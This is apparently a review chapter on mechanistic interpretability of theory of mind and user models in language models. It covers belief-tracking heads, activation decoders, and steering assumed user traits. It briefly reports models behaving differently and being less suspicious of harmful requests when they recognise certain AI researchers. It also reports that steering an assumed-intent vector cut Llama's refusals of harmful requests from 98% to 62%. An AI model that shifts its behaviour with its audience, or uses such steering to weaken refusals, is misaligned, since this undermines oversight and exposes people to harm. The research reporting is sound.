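Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) applied the brain researchers' method to 11 language models in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. They ran ten false-belief and ten false-photograph stories through each model and selected the 1% of units (single numbers in the layers' outputs) whose response to the belief stories most exceeded their response to the photograph stories. They then set these units to zero and tested the models on three collections of false-belief questions.

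Removing the supposed belief units did no significantly greater damage to the answers about beliefs than removing random units. Removing units that responded more to hard arithmetic than to easy arithmetic did more damage than removing the supposed belief units. These results show that a difference in activity is a poor guide to which units matter. Belief-specific units may still exist, since twenty stories may be too few to find them.

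Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, used a much larger set of 100 new stories for each condition and did find units that affected theory-of-mind performance. Their results suggest that models also use some of this machinery to work out what speakers imply without saying it. Across 48 models, accuracy on the two kinds of task correlated at 0.68, and theory-of-mind scores predicted a model's grasp of implied meaning better than general language scores did. They call the evidence suggestive. Even if it holds up, we still would not know whether the machinery works for photographs, because understanding what a speaker implies also involves thinking about minds.

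### Alice, a photograph and a Python list

Sahin and colleagues tested this by comparing belief stories with matched versions about photographs and computer code. In one of their three stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue, and Bob then drives it to Juniper Lane. Alice either watches him move it or has already left. The model has to say where she would go to find the truck. The other two stories also ask what a character would do or say, so the experiment tests predicted behaviour and not only stated beliefs. In the photograph version, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before or after the move, and the model has to say where the truck is in the picture.

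The code version uses two ways of assigning a list in Python. If `a` is a list of letters, the instruction `b = a.copy()` makes a separate list, so when the program later replaces an R in `a` with an S, `b` still has the R. The instruction `b = a` only gives the same list a second name (an alias), so `b` has the S too. The copy is like Alice's belief if she leaves before the change, and the alias is like her belief if she keeps watching.

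To find the heads involved, Sahin and colleagues swapped the output of one attention head at a time between two prompts and measured the effect on the answer in logits. A logit is the raw score that a language model gives to a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. The difference between two logits is the log odds between the two tokens, and raising it by 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The score for a head is

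s = [z\*(predicted) − z\*(correct)] − [z(predicted) − z(correct)]

Here z is a logit in the normal run and z\* is the same logit after the swap. "Correct" is the right answer to the original prompt, and "predicted" is the answer the model should give if the head carries the information in question. If the swap changes the difference from −4 to −1, the head scores 3.

The choice of prompts determines what a high score means, so to find heads that carry whether a belief is out of date, the researchers paired stories with the same right answer. In one, Alice misses the truck moving from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane, so she will go to Elm Avenue. In the other, she watches it move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue, so she will also go to Elm Avenue. If a head's output in the first story encodes "out of date", copying it into the second should push the model towards Juniper Lane, which is the truck's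 old location in the second story and the wrong answer in both. A head that carries only the answer "Elm Avenue" would have no such effect.

The search for heads that carry the answer used pairs of stories in which Alice misses the move in both stories but the two streets trade places. In a third set of pairs, the streets trade places and Alice misses the move in only one of the two stories.

### Two groups of heads

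In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 1,920 heads, the heads that carry information about whether the belief is out of date are mostly in layers 29 to 35. Sahin and colleagues call these divergence heads. The heads that retrieve the answer are mostly in layers 36 to 46. The groups overlap a little, but the two sets of scores correlate at only 0.21. When the stories differed in both the answer and whether the belief was out of date, the sum of a head's two scores correlated with its effect at 0.98, compared with 0.81 and 0.72 for the individual scores. The two groups came in a similar order in Gemma-2-27B, and the summed scores fit equally well.

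The divergence scores were similar across the three tasks, with correlations of 0.87 between beliefs and code, 0.85 between photographs and code, and 0.76 between beliefs and photographs. Oddly, the belief scores were closer to the code scores than to the photograph scores, although the belief and photograph tasks both use stories and the code task uses Python. The photograph scores also leave about 42% of the variation in the belief scores unexplained (1 − 0.76²). This could be noise, or it could partly reflect heads that matter more for beliefs.

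The researchers also used steering to test whether the heads carry the signal in the same form for beliefs, photographs and code. They took 22 heads chosen for their effect on belief stories and computed the average difference in each head's output between outdated and up-to-date prompts, separately for each of the three domains. They then pushed the heads along each direction while the model answered belief questions, and measured how far its preference moved towards the wrong answer, compared with a random push of the same size. The directions derived from beliefs moved it by 20.9 logits, those from photographs by 23.2 and those from code by 15.6. Pushing the opposite way moved the preference away from the wrong answer.

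The table gives the effect in each task as a percentage of what that task's own directions achieved.

| Prompts about | Belief directions | Photograph directions | Code directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| beliefs | 100 | 111 | 75 |
| photographs | 68 | 100 | 23 |
| code | 36 | 39 | 100 |

In the top row, the photograph directions do slightly better than the belief directions, even though the researchers computed and tested the belief directions on the same prompts, which should have favoured them. Results vary more in the other rows. Code directions have little effect on photograph prompts, so part of the signal must depend on the subject matter.

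Even logit shifts as large as these need not change the model's answer. In another experiment on the same model, the researchers subtracted the average difference between false-belief and true-belief prompts from the residual stream after layer 41. In false-belief stories, this lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 13.5 logits on average, but accuracy fell only from 96.9% to 94.2%. The retrieval heads in the next layers did shift their attention from the truck's old location to its current one. Adding the difference in true-belief stories lowered accuracy from 92.9% to 64.4%, but adding a direction computed from shuffled labels lowered it to 78.2%, so about half of the drop may be general disruption.

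The outdated location always came first in the stories, so the heads might have been tracking word order instead. Code made it possible to separate the two. Across 144 short programs, the divergence heads' outputs depended much more on whether b was a copy or an alias than on position. Swapping the heads' outputs still worked when the right answer was at the same position in both programs. In another test, where only some entries of a list had changed, the outputs reflected whether b was a separate copy more than whether the relevant entry differed, though position also had a clear influence there.

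If that carries over to people, the heads may mark Alice's whole picture of the street as out of date once she leaves, even the parts that haven't changed. This would be a coarser signal than "Alice is wrong about the truck". The heads' activity also reveals little about what that picture contains. By contrast, according to one imaging study that Sahin and colleagues cite, activity in the right temporoparietal junction reflects what somebody believes and not whether it is true.

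These findings may also explain why Jamaa and colleagues found so little. If a model uses the same components for beliefs and photographs, subtracting its response to photographs removes those components, and the remaining units may contribute little to its answer.

### What the experiment leaves open

Sahin and colleagues conclude that the models rely on general mechanisms in these tasks, but they do not rule out additional circuits for beliefs. They tested two models on three regular story templates. Each story had one change and no beliefs about beliefs, so a model could pass by using a fairly abstract template. The stories also had only two possible locations, which makes it hard to distinguish a signal for the stored location from a simple bias towards the older one.

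Another reason for caution is that they swapped activations only at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. By then it must already have worked out that Alice was out of sight, that the photographer came too early or that `copy` makes a separate list. Those steps need different knowledge, and most people would call the one about Alice taking her perspective. A mechanism specific to minds could do that step earlier and pass its result to general heads at the end. A better way to look for it would be to swap activations at the sentence about Alice leaving and compare the results with those for the photographer.

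### Paintings, hypotheticals and the past

Outdated records are one kind of alternative to the facts. A cup that is red in reality may be green in a painting, may have been blue yesterday, and might be brown if things were different. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier treated all of these, along with beliefs, as "mental spaces" that language builds in the same way, whereas formal theories of meaning treat them separately because they follow different logical rules. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, tested which view fits language models better. They built on their earlier finding that a model stores a value in one place and selects whose value to report in another.

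The researchers trained a small set of directions to switch a model's answer from the real colour to the colour given in one kind of context, such as a hypothetical, and then used the same directions in the other contexts. They measured transfer much as in their earlier paper, with random directions as the zero point. If the directions change every answer in their own context and 83% in the others, while random ones change 37%, the transfer index is (0.83 − 0.37) / (1 − 0.37), or 0.73. They decided in advance to count an index of 0.7 or more as a shared mechanism. Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.73, Pythia-2.8B 0.89 and Falcon3-3B 0.71, just above the threshold. Belief was no more separate from hypotheticals than other kinds of context were. The main exception was paintings, since directions trained on them transferred less well.

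A swap that simply carried a colour into the answer would also work in every context. Steele and colleagues ruled this out for paintings with the different-colour control from their earlier paper. They report that control only for Qwen models, so the evidence from the other two model families is weaker.

The result can be reconciled with their earlier paper, in which belief and reality had separate selectors, if the shared mechanism selects "something other than reality". That would be enough for the new texts, because each contained only the real colour and one alternative, but it would not be enough to choose between two alternatives. When a text gave both what Alice believes and what she used to believe, the selector for one had no effect on the other. The researchers leave open whether a painting and a belief, for example, would also have separate selectors if both appeared in one text.

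### Heads and weights that look specific

*Mechanist* reports separate "belief heads", based on experiments that an AI research system designed and ran. The experiments use three kinds of question. A world-knowledge question asks where the 2026 World Cup final is held. The other two first state that James believes it is in Los Angeles, when it is really in New Jersey. An "attributed belief" question then asks where James thinks the final is, and a "personal belief" question, despite its name, asks where it really is.

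In Pythia-1B, switching off one head reduced accuracy on James's belief from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on the facts when his belief contradicted them only fell from 78% to 71%. Switching off three other heads reduced accuracy on the facts from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on James's belief to 100%. Switching off random heads had little effect. OLMo and Qwen2.5 had similar heads, although in larger models the function of the three heads was spread over many.

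This is good evidence that the models handle the two questions differently, but it doesn't show that the first head is specific to beliefs. Los Angeles is the only city in the text, so a model can answer the question about James by copying it. To give the real location, the model has to recall New Jersey and not copy Los Angeles. A copying head and a few recall heads would produce the same results, including the rise to 100%. The selection procedure also excluded heads that were important for world knowledge, which guaranteed some separation between the selected heads and those used to recall plain facts. A version beginning "The leaflet says the final is in Los Angeles" would test whether the first head's effect depends on the text describing someone's belief.

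The system also improved performance by amplifying such heads when a question called for them. The gain was largest, at 15.3 percentage points, in Pythia-410M, the only model in which the system had found no clearly separate belief heads. A performance gain from amplifying heads is therefore poor evidence that they are labelled correctly.

*Mechanist* separates beliefs from facts, while Sahin and colleagues compare beliefs with other records that differ from the facts, so their findings do not contradict each other. Steele and colleagues found both patterns, in that the alternatives to reality were separate from it but overlapped with one another.

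Work on individual weights supports the same conclusion. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025) describes a method for finding the weights to which theory-of-mind performance is most sensitive. Disturbing as little as 0.001% of these weights clearly lowered that performance. According to the abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' article *AI Models Form Theory-of-Mind Beliefs*, the same disturbance also impaired language understanding and the ability to locate information in a text. The article itself, however, presents the weights as a small, specialised set for social reasoning.

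The sensitive weights are closely tied to the way a model encodes word positions. Many models rotate the vectors that attention heads compare by an angle that depends on each word's position, and disturbing the weights changed the angles between those vectors. A model with that damage would have trouble keeping track of many things, including who left before the marble moved, so the weights could be necessary for theory of mind without being specific to it.

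### What a reading labelled "belief" may be detecting

A signal like the one in the divergence heads is likely to give an inspector false alarms when a text contains an old version of something. Photographs, superseded maps and copied data could all trigger it even when nobody in the text is mistaken. A selector like the one Steele and colleagues found could also respond to a painting, a hypothetical or a statement about last year. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they found that their belief selector also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced", so it detects more than the word "believes".

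A few control prompts can expose these errors. Suppose a probe is meant to detect Alice's false belief about where the food truck is after Bob has moved it.

| What happens | The question is about | Alice has a false belief | The record in question is out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice misses the move | where Alice will go | yes | yes |
| Alice sees the move | where Alice will go | no | no |
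| Alice sees the move, but a photograph is older | what the photograph shows | no | yes |
| Alice misses the move | where Bob will go | yes | no |

Many experiments use only the first two rows, which cannot distinguish between the possibilities. In the last two rows, a probe for Alice's false belief and a detector of outdated records should give opposite results. If the probe gives no signal in the last row, the model may not have inferred Alice's belief, because nobody asked about her.

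Other useful cases are an outdated sign, a story that mentions the new location first, and a story in which the truck leaves and comes back while Alice is away. In that story she misses two events, but her belief is true.

A signal that fails the photograph test can still be part of a correct attribution. For example, a general signal for "use the old value", together with a question about Alice, can lead the model to predict that she will go to Elm Avenue. This prediction is an attribution to Alice because it changes with what she saw and not with what Bob or the photographer saw. An inspector can't tell from the signal alone whose record it concerns or what that record contains, and so has to identify both as well.

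The model must also use the same value when it predicts Alice's behaviour, and results from Steele and colleagues give a reason to check this. They gave Qwen2.5-3B the colour of an object and a rule that blue and green things go to Anna and red and brown things to Ben. Changing one set of directions always changed the model's answer about the colour, but never its answer about who would get the object. Changing another set always changed the answer about the recipient, but changed the answer about the colour only 32% of the time. The separation was less clean in Falcon3-3B, and the texts were about plain facts rather than beliefs. If beliefs work the same way, changing the street in the belief that the model attributes to Alice could change its answer about what she thinks without changing its prediction of where she will go.

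## Reading what a chat assistant assumes about its user

A user asks a chat assistant which tram goes to the city museum in Mill Street, but the museum moved to the harbour last year. The assistant may assume that she is a tourist and that she wants to see the collection. It may also represent her as believing that the museum is still in Mill Street. The first two are assumptions about who she is and what she wants. Only the third is a belief attributed to her, and it is false, like Sally's belief about the marble. An assistant that got the first two right but missed her mistake would send her to the museum's old address.

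An assistant's user model is the set of assumptions it forms about its user. Most attempts to read user models have looked for the user's traits and aims, not for the beliefs the assistant attributes to the user. A trait is evidence of what somebody knows, but it doesn't settle what the assistant assumed they knew. For example, if an assistant leaves out a dosage warning, a reading of its user model might show that it took the user to be a nurse. That reading wouldn't show whether the assistant assumed she knew the dose.

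Assistants behave differently depending on who the user seems to be. Coding tools often put the user's email address into the model's context, and some models can recognise authors by their writing style. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues report that when the user seems to be a particular AI researcher or a member of certain AI organisations, models including Claude Sonnet 5 can state lower confidence about their own behaviour and be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests. The effects vary by model and by the person recognised.

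### Assumptions that show in the replies

The assistant may be wrong about the user, so labels giving the user's real traits would have the same weakness as labels giving a story character's correct belief. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, instead take their labels from the model's replies. If a user asks where to renew a driving licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, it has evidently assumed that the user lives in Japan. They call this a revealed belief. It is the model's own belief about the user, not one it attributes to the user. Their definition of a user trait would include "knowledge of a particular fact", but their main tests cover traits such as gender, country, occupation and religion.

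The researchers, who work at the AI research laboratory Transluce, built a training set covering 80 traits with 3 to 20 possible values each. Each example has a system prompt, which is a background instruction to the assistant, and a question from the user. The system prompt might mention that the user exercises a few times a month, and the question might be how many calories to eat per day. The model wrote two replies to each pair. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, then judged which value of the trait each reply assumed, with the answer options in ten different orders. The revealed belief is the average of the judge's probabilities:

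p(a) = average over replies and orders of p_judge(a | reply)

The training set includes an example only if the most probable value matched the system prompt and was more probable with that prompt than without it. The second condition removes default assumptions, such as that the user is American. For Llama-3.1-8B, 78,964 of 399,232 examples (about one in five) met both conditions. The training set therefore represents cases in which an assumption shows clearly in the reply, and provides little evidence about weaker assumptions that may affect a conversation gradually.

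### Decoders that put activations into words

Choi and colleagues trained a decoder, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations, like the second copy in *CoSToM*. Decoders differ in how they receive the activations and whether they need training. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) compares several, adapted so that each receives a single vector from the last word position. Patchscopes replaces a meaningless placeholder word in the decoder's prompt with this vector, and SelfIE replaces five. Neither requires training. LatentQA also replaces a placeholder, while Activation Oracles add the vector to what is already at that position. Both train the decoder on questions with known answers.

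The decoder is usually a copy of the model under inspection. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps by training several models to describe what activates a given direction in Llama-3.1-8B, then scoring how well the descriptions predicted the direction's activation on new text. When the directions were whole activations, a copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored about 50 out of 100, Llama-3.1-70B scored 34 at best and Qwen3-8B scored 21. The older Llama-3-8B did nearly as well as the copy, so the advantage seems to come from having similar activations rather than from self-description itself. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) also found that decoders from the same family were usually better, especially at recovering specific facts, though decoders from another family could still recover the gist.

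Choi and colleagues gave their decoder only the activations at the user's question, to stop it from reading the trait directly from the system prompt. They put these activations in place of a row of question marks, added a question after them such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?", and trained the decoder to answer with the revealed belief.

They then tested the decoder on PRISM, a set of real conversations whose participants had answered a survey about themselves. For Llama-3.1-8B, the decoder's answer matched the user's gender in 61% of cases, while asking the model directly gave the right answer in 56%. In 73% of cases, the decoder's answer matched the gender the model had assumed, a higher rate than that of a linear probe trained on users' real gender. Labels taken from the model's own behaviour therefore seem to help in reading what it assumes about users' gender.

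The result for Llama-3.1-70B is less convincing. The decoder got 47% of users' genders right, which is about what random guessing between "man" and "woman" would achieve. Asking the model got 26% right with an open question and 6% when the researchers gave it options. Choi and colleagues suggest, perhaps rightly, that asking may become less reliable as models improve.

### Descriptions without labelled answers

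All these trained decoders need questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training two models together. The first writes a description z of an activation h, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training minimises

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

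where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. They report the quality as the fraction of variance explained,

1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A description that carries no information scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. Nobody has to decide in advance which trait to ask about, and the descriptions do mention traits of the user, such as gender or occupation, that can be inferred from the context.

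The researchers, at Anthropic, used the method on an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes replied in Russian to a message written entirely in English. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a possible native Russian speaker. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" in the message to "champagne", so that word alone did not explain the behaviour. Following up on the descriptions, they found faulty training data in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

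The descriptions were useful for finding the fault, but it is less clear whether the model represented something about the user. The faulty data would have taught it that English with certain features precedes a Russian reply, and it could learn this without assuming anything about the person typing. If the model represented only that the reply would be in Russian, a description of that could easily become a claim about the user's first language.

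Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that descriptions usually get the theme right but can include false details, such as a king whom the text never mentions. Claims that recur at several neighbouring words are more likely to be true. To check whether a description matters to the model's behaviour, they edited one. Claude was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", and the description of its activations mentioned rabbits and carrots. They changed these to mice and cheese, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to Claude's activations. Claude then switched to a mouse rhyme about half the time. The same method could test whether an assumption about the user's first language affects the model's behaviour.

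In *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), an encoder compresses the activations into a short list of active concepts, and the decoder has to predict the model's behaviour from that list. An inspector can therefore see which concepts the decoder's answer drew on, though, as with any bottleneck, a concept can carry more information than its label suggests.

### When the decoder makes its own guess

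A decoder may also infer an answer from its own knowledge of people. If a user mentions eating kimchi for breakfast, the decoder may recover the word "kimchi" from the activations and guess that the user is Korean. This guess would look like the assistant's assumption even if the assistant had made no such assumption.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether decoders read anything beyond the input by comparing them with a reader that receives only the text. They used questions from earlier decoder studies, such as what currency a country uses. With Llama-3.1-8B, a trained LatentQA decoder and the text-only reader both averaged 64%, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral-8B, the text-only reader scored 68% and the trained decoder 61%. Good scores on these questions therefore do not show that a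 decoder reads more than the input text.

They also trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, then gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama. Using activations from a single layer, this two-step method averaged 64% over the six kinds of question, compared with 61% for the decoder. The activations evidently preserve enough of the text for another model to infer the answers from a reconstruction. Some training methods encourage this kind of reconstruction. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* first trains its adapter to reconstruct the source text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that similar training improves the answers of Activation Oracles.

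In a harder test, Li and colleagues taught the model under inspection facts about invented people. The decoder had never learned these facts. In the first version, the people's traits matched what their names suggested. The second version shuffled the traits among the people, and the third used made-up names and traits. The table gives the accuracy in identifying each person's country of origin.

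| What the inspected model had learned | Text-only reader | Trained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| traits that fit the names | 36% | 72% |
| the same traits, shuffled | 2% | 3% |
| made-up names and traits | 0% | 0% |

The decoder did well only when it could have guessed the answer from the name. When it was given activations from the model trained on shuffled traits, its answers matched the original, stereotypical traits better than the shuffled traits that model had learned.

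The zeros in the last row may have another cause. Language models often work out a fact only when a question calls for it, so the activations at a person's name may not have contained the country. The reverse test avoids this problem. Li and colleagues taught the made-up facts to the decoder but not to the inspected model, so a faithful decoder should not have been able to recover them. The trained decoder still got 12% to 45% right, depending on the trait. Each trait had at most ten possible answers, so guessing could explain the lowest scores but probably not the highest.

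A text-only comparison is harder to interpret when the decoder is a copy of the assistant, because the copy shares the assistant's stereotypes and its guesses from the text would repeat the assistant's mistakes. This weakens the PRISM result, since the decoder is also Llama and may infer the same gender from the same words instead of reading Llama's assumption from the activations. A better text-only comparison would train the same decoder on the text of the conversations instead of the activations. Asking the model outright is not a fair comparison, because models often avoid guessing somebody's gender.

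The examples with system prompts are less open to the objection that the decoder infers its answer from the question alone. "How many calories should I be eating per day?" contains no clue about how often the user exercises, so the decoder must rely on information that the model carried forward from the system prompt. That information could still be the prompt's wording rather than a conclusion about the user.

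Li and colleagues propose looking for inputs on which the inspected model and the decoder would give different answers. For example, one could train an assistant to treat everyone who mentions kimchi as Norwegian, then apply a decoder without this training. If the decoder answered "Norwegian", it would be reading the assistant, whereas "Korean" would be its own guess.

### Changing the assumption and leaving the text alone

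Researchers can also avoid this problem by using interventions. If they change the activations but not the conversation, a reader that relied only on the original words would give the same answer as before, even though the assistant's replies may change.

Choi and colleagues first used the decoder to adjust the activations in 20 small steps, each of which made the decoder more likely to name a different trait. They then let the assistant reply using the altered activations. They compared a decoder that received activations from a single middle layer with one that received them from every layer. Both read users' traits about equally well, but only the decoder that read every layer could reliably change the assistant's replies. With the single-layer decoder, the readout switched to the new trait, but the assistant mostly replied as before.

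Someone who looked only at the single-layer readout would have thought the assistant had changed its assumption about the user. A similar gap between reading and control appeared in a decoder trained on Pan and colleagues' original LatentQA questions, which were not specifically about users. It read self-descriptions almost perfectly but was worse at changing the assistant's replies.

The second test did not use the decoder to find the change. It relied on circuit tracing, which looks for the parts of a model that produce a particular answer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, trace circuits through neurons, the individual numbers inside the blocks that process each word position between the attention steps. In its simplest form, a neuron's score is

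score(v) = v × ∂m/∂v

where v is the neuron's activation and m measures the model's preference for its answer. A neuron with an activation of 2 scores 0.6 if raising it by 1 would raise m by 0.3. The slope comes from a simplified version of the model that replaces the nonlinear steps with linear approximations for that input, but the researchers test the selected neurons in the original model.

On a test of verb agreement, about 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of Llama-3.1-8B's preference for the right verb. When the model was asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, suppressing a small group of "Texas" neurons made it name capitals of other states. The method finds neurons related to a known property, such as a user's country, by checking how often each neuron scores higher on an example with that property than on one without it.

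Automatic descriptions of these neurons need checking. One neuron contributed almost exclusively when the answer to an addition problem ended in 7, but its description was about years in texts on US presidents.

Choi and colleagues applied circuit tracing to short self-descriptions by users, such as one from somebody who cannot start the day without kimchi stew. The user then asked for a realistic Wikipedia biography infobox, the panel of basic facts beside an article. The researchers wrote the start of the infobox themselves, up to "country =", so that the model's next word would show which country it assumed the user was from. They identified 14 neurons that influenced the answer "France", 26 for "India" and 8 for "South Korea". They then pushed these neurons towards extreme values while the model read the user's message.

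As the researchers activated the France neurons more strongly, the model became more likely to write "France", although the message was still about kimchi. The decoder's answer also shifted, following the model's fairly closely. The decoder had never been trained on such interventions, and the single-layer version did as well as the other. This is stronger evidence than the PRISM scores that the decoder reads something the assistant uses, because nothing in the message suggested France.

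We do not yet know what the neurons represent. In a talk at IAIFI (2024), an American institute for AI and physics, Fernanda Viégas asked whether a user model is a "world model or a word model". When somebody writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", a probe classifies the user as wealthy, but it may only have detected a word associated with wealth. The France neurons could likewise represent France as a topic, and when that topic is strongly active, the model might write "France" in anybody's infobox. One could check by asking in the same conversation for an infobox about the user's Brazilian neighbour. If the model writes "France" there too, the neurons are not specific to the user.

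### Compressing what the model answers about its user

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, extract a user model without a decoder that writes sentences. They give a language model a conversation and ask it multiple-choice questions about the user, varying the wording and the order of the options. The averaged probabilities, b, serve as the model's beliefs about the user. The method then compresses the conversation into a short vector from which a second copy of the model can reproduce the same answers:

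1. The first copy reads the conversation. A learned matrix A turns its activation h at the last word into 128 numbers, v = Ah.
2. The second copy reads only a question about the user. A learned matrix B adds the 128 numbers to its activation, h′ = h + Bv.
3. Training adjusts A and B to minimise D_KL(b ‖ b̂), where b̂ is the second copy's answer. Both copies stay frozen.

The researchers used about 58,000 conversations and adversarial prompts with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The questions covered 13 properties of the user. Some are traits, namely gender, continent, education and income. Others are about aims and manner, such as whether the user's intent is benign and whether they seek the truth or confirmation. Political orientation and trust in AI come closest to the user's opinions, but no question covers whether the user believes a particular statement.

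Linear probes could read the model's answers from the 128 numbers almost as well as from the full activation, which is 32 times longer. The difference was at most four percentage points on a score that gives rare and common answers equal weight. The vector comes from the end of the conversation, before any question about the user, so much of the information about the user is already available by then. This makes sense, since a user's traits can affect every reply. By contrast, a model seems to look up the contents of a box in a story only when asked.

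The vector may still contain clues from the conversation instead of conclusions about the user. The 13 questions have only 44 possible answers, so the vector's 128 numbers have room to record that somebody mentioned the Eiffel Tower. The second copy could infer "European" from that.

Adding the average difference between two groups of users to the vector changed Llama-3.1-8B's answer about the user in 78% of cases. The same procedure on full activations changed the answer in 21% of cases, and a random change of equal size did so in 13%. However, adding the difference to the vector also changed 37% of the answers about the other 12 properties, so editing one assumption often alters others.

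Linear probes trained on artificial statements about users did badly on natural conversations. They scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on new artificial examples, but only about 0.4 on users in natural conversations. Probes trained on the model's answers about natural conversations scored about 0.7 on such conversations. Part of the drop may occur because the labels differ, since the artificial examples have a correct answer and the natural ones are labelled with whatever the model assumed. Even so, a near-perfect score on sentences like "I am a student" is a poor predictor of how well a probe will work in practice.

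The two studies also suggest that the assumed user depends on how researchers measure it. Holmov and colleagues found that the average user vector in all three models, including Llama-3.1-8B, corresponds to a middle-income European man. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama-3.1 models to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always a woman. The models' storytelling habits may explain the difference, in which case a story is not a direct measure of what the model assumes about its user. Multiple-choice answers are no more reliable, because a model may not act on the belief it states.

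### Assumed intent and refusals

Holmov and colleagues therefore tested whether changing an assumption affects what the model does. Llama-3.1-8B refused a set of harmful requests 98% of the time. When they shifted its user vector from "adversarial" to "benign", it refused the same requests 62% of the time. Random changes of equal size had a much smaller effect, as did changing the user's represented gender.

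They conclude that refusal depends partly on the model's judgement of the user's intent. The shift does affect refusals, but it is less certain that the direction represents intent. The directions for benign intent, trust in AI, tolerance of errors and a conversational manner were nearly the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 means identical. The direction could also represent how harmful the request is, since harmful requests and adversarial users occur together in the training data. Changing the represented gender does not test this possibility. Keeping the request fixed while varying who wants it would help. For example, a user could forward a stranger's request and ask how to respond.

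### From an assumed opinion to agreement

Assistants often agree with their users too readily. This tendency, called sycophancy, could come from how the assistant represents the user's beliefs or from how it represents the user's aims. Suppose a user is sure that a friend was wrong to be offended and asks, "Did I do something wrong?" The assistant may represent the user as believing that the friend overreacted and adopt that opinion. Or it may represent the user as wanting comfort and say something soothing, whatever the user believes. The difference matters for any remedy, because an assistant has to represent a mistaken belief in order to correct it, and removing that representation could make it less able to help.

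The evidence from activations covers only part of this chain. Choi and colleagues give sycophancy as a reason for extracting user models, but they did not change a represented opinion and measure the effect on agreement. Holmov and colleagues included "confirmation-seeking" among the user's possible aims, but their main behavioural test measured refusal. That test makes it plausible that an assumption about the user can change the answer to the same question, but it does not establish that a represented opinion can.

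Models carry stated opinions in their activations, since the probes of Farquhar and colleagues detected what Alice thought of a film. To test whether such an opinion leads an assistant to agree with its user, researchers could use two conversations in which the user asks the same factual question but holds opposite opinions about the answer. They would swap the activations that seem to hold the opinion, leave the question unchanged, and see whether the assistant's answer switches too. A third conversation should attribute the opinion to the user's neighbour. If swapping the neighbour's opinion has the same effect, the assistant may be repeating a suggestion from the text rather than deferring to its user. The researchers would also need to ask the assistant what the user believes after the swap, to check that the swap changed the belief it attributes to the user and not only its own answer.

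### Who else could read it

A user may not want an assistant to infer her ethnicity or personal beliefs at all. *Language Models Model Us* points out that such inference is a privacy risk, whether the model misuses the information or somebody uses the model to obtain it.

Tools for reading user models can help detect such inferences, but they also create an explicit record of what was only a diffuse tendency in the replies. Holmov and colleagues warn that others could use their method to profile users, and that nobody should base decisions about individuals on the extracted vectors, which may be inaccurate or stereotyped. Choi and colleagues suggest using readouts to block personalisation based on traits that users did not mean to disclose. As a rule of thumb, they consider personalisation legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse it. Applying that rule requires telling the user what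 the assistant has assumed.

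## Showing people what a model attributes

A user can object to an assistant's assumptions about her only if she can see them in a form she understands. Rabinowitz and colleagues wanted to make artificial agents similarly understandable when they built ToMnet. They proposed leaving the opaque agent unchanged and training a second network to describe it in human terms to the people who deal with it.

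### A second system to describe the first

The case for an intermediary is based on how people understand each other. Rabinowitz and colleagues point out that people predict each other's behaviour from beliefs, desires and intentions, without estimating the activity of neurons. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the researchers judge an account of behaviour by how useful it is for prediction and planning, not by how closely it matches the mechanism. A complete list of a network's weights matches the mechanism perfectly, but it gives people little idea of where the network might go wrong.

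An intermediary also works on agents that already exist. Grupen's concept bottlenecks make agents expose their own estimates, but each agent has to be built and trained that way. ToMnet needed only observations of agents' behaviour to distinguish those that explored mazes clockwise from those that explored them anticlockwise, and nobody had specified that distinction beforehand.

The main objection is that an observer can predict behaviour well but misdescribe its cause. Suppose a warehouse robot keeps driving to an empty shelf. An observer might say the robot believes a parcel is still there, when it is following a fixed route. Both explanations predict that the robot will drive there again. But a manager who trusted the observer's explanation would correct the robot's parcel records, and the robot would keep driving to the shelf.

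The description also depends on which agents the observer has learned from. In their simplest experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnets on agents that moved at random, each with its own fixed probabilities for the five possible actions. If the observer sees such an agent step left once, the ideal estimate of the chance that it will step left next time is

(α + 1) / (5α + 1)

where α describes the population. With α = 0.01, nearly every agent has one favourite action, and the estimate is 96%. With α = 3, most agents mix their actions, and it is 25%. ToMnet's predictions came close to the ideal ones. So two observers could watch the same step and describe the agent as almost always going left or as having hardly any preference, and each would be reliable only for agents like those in its training.

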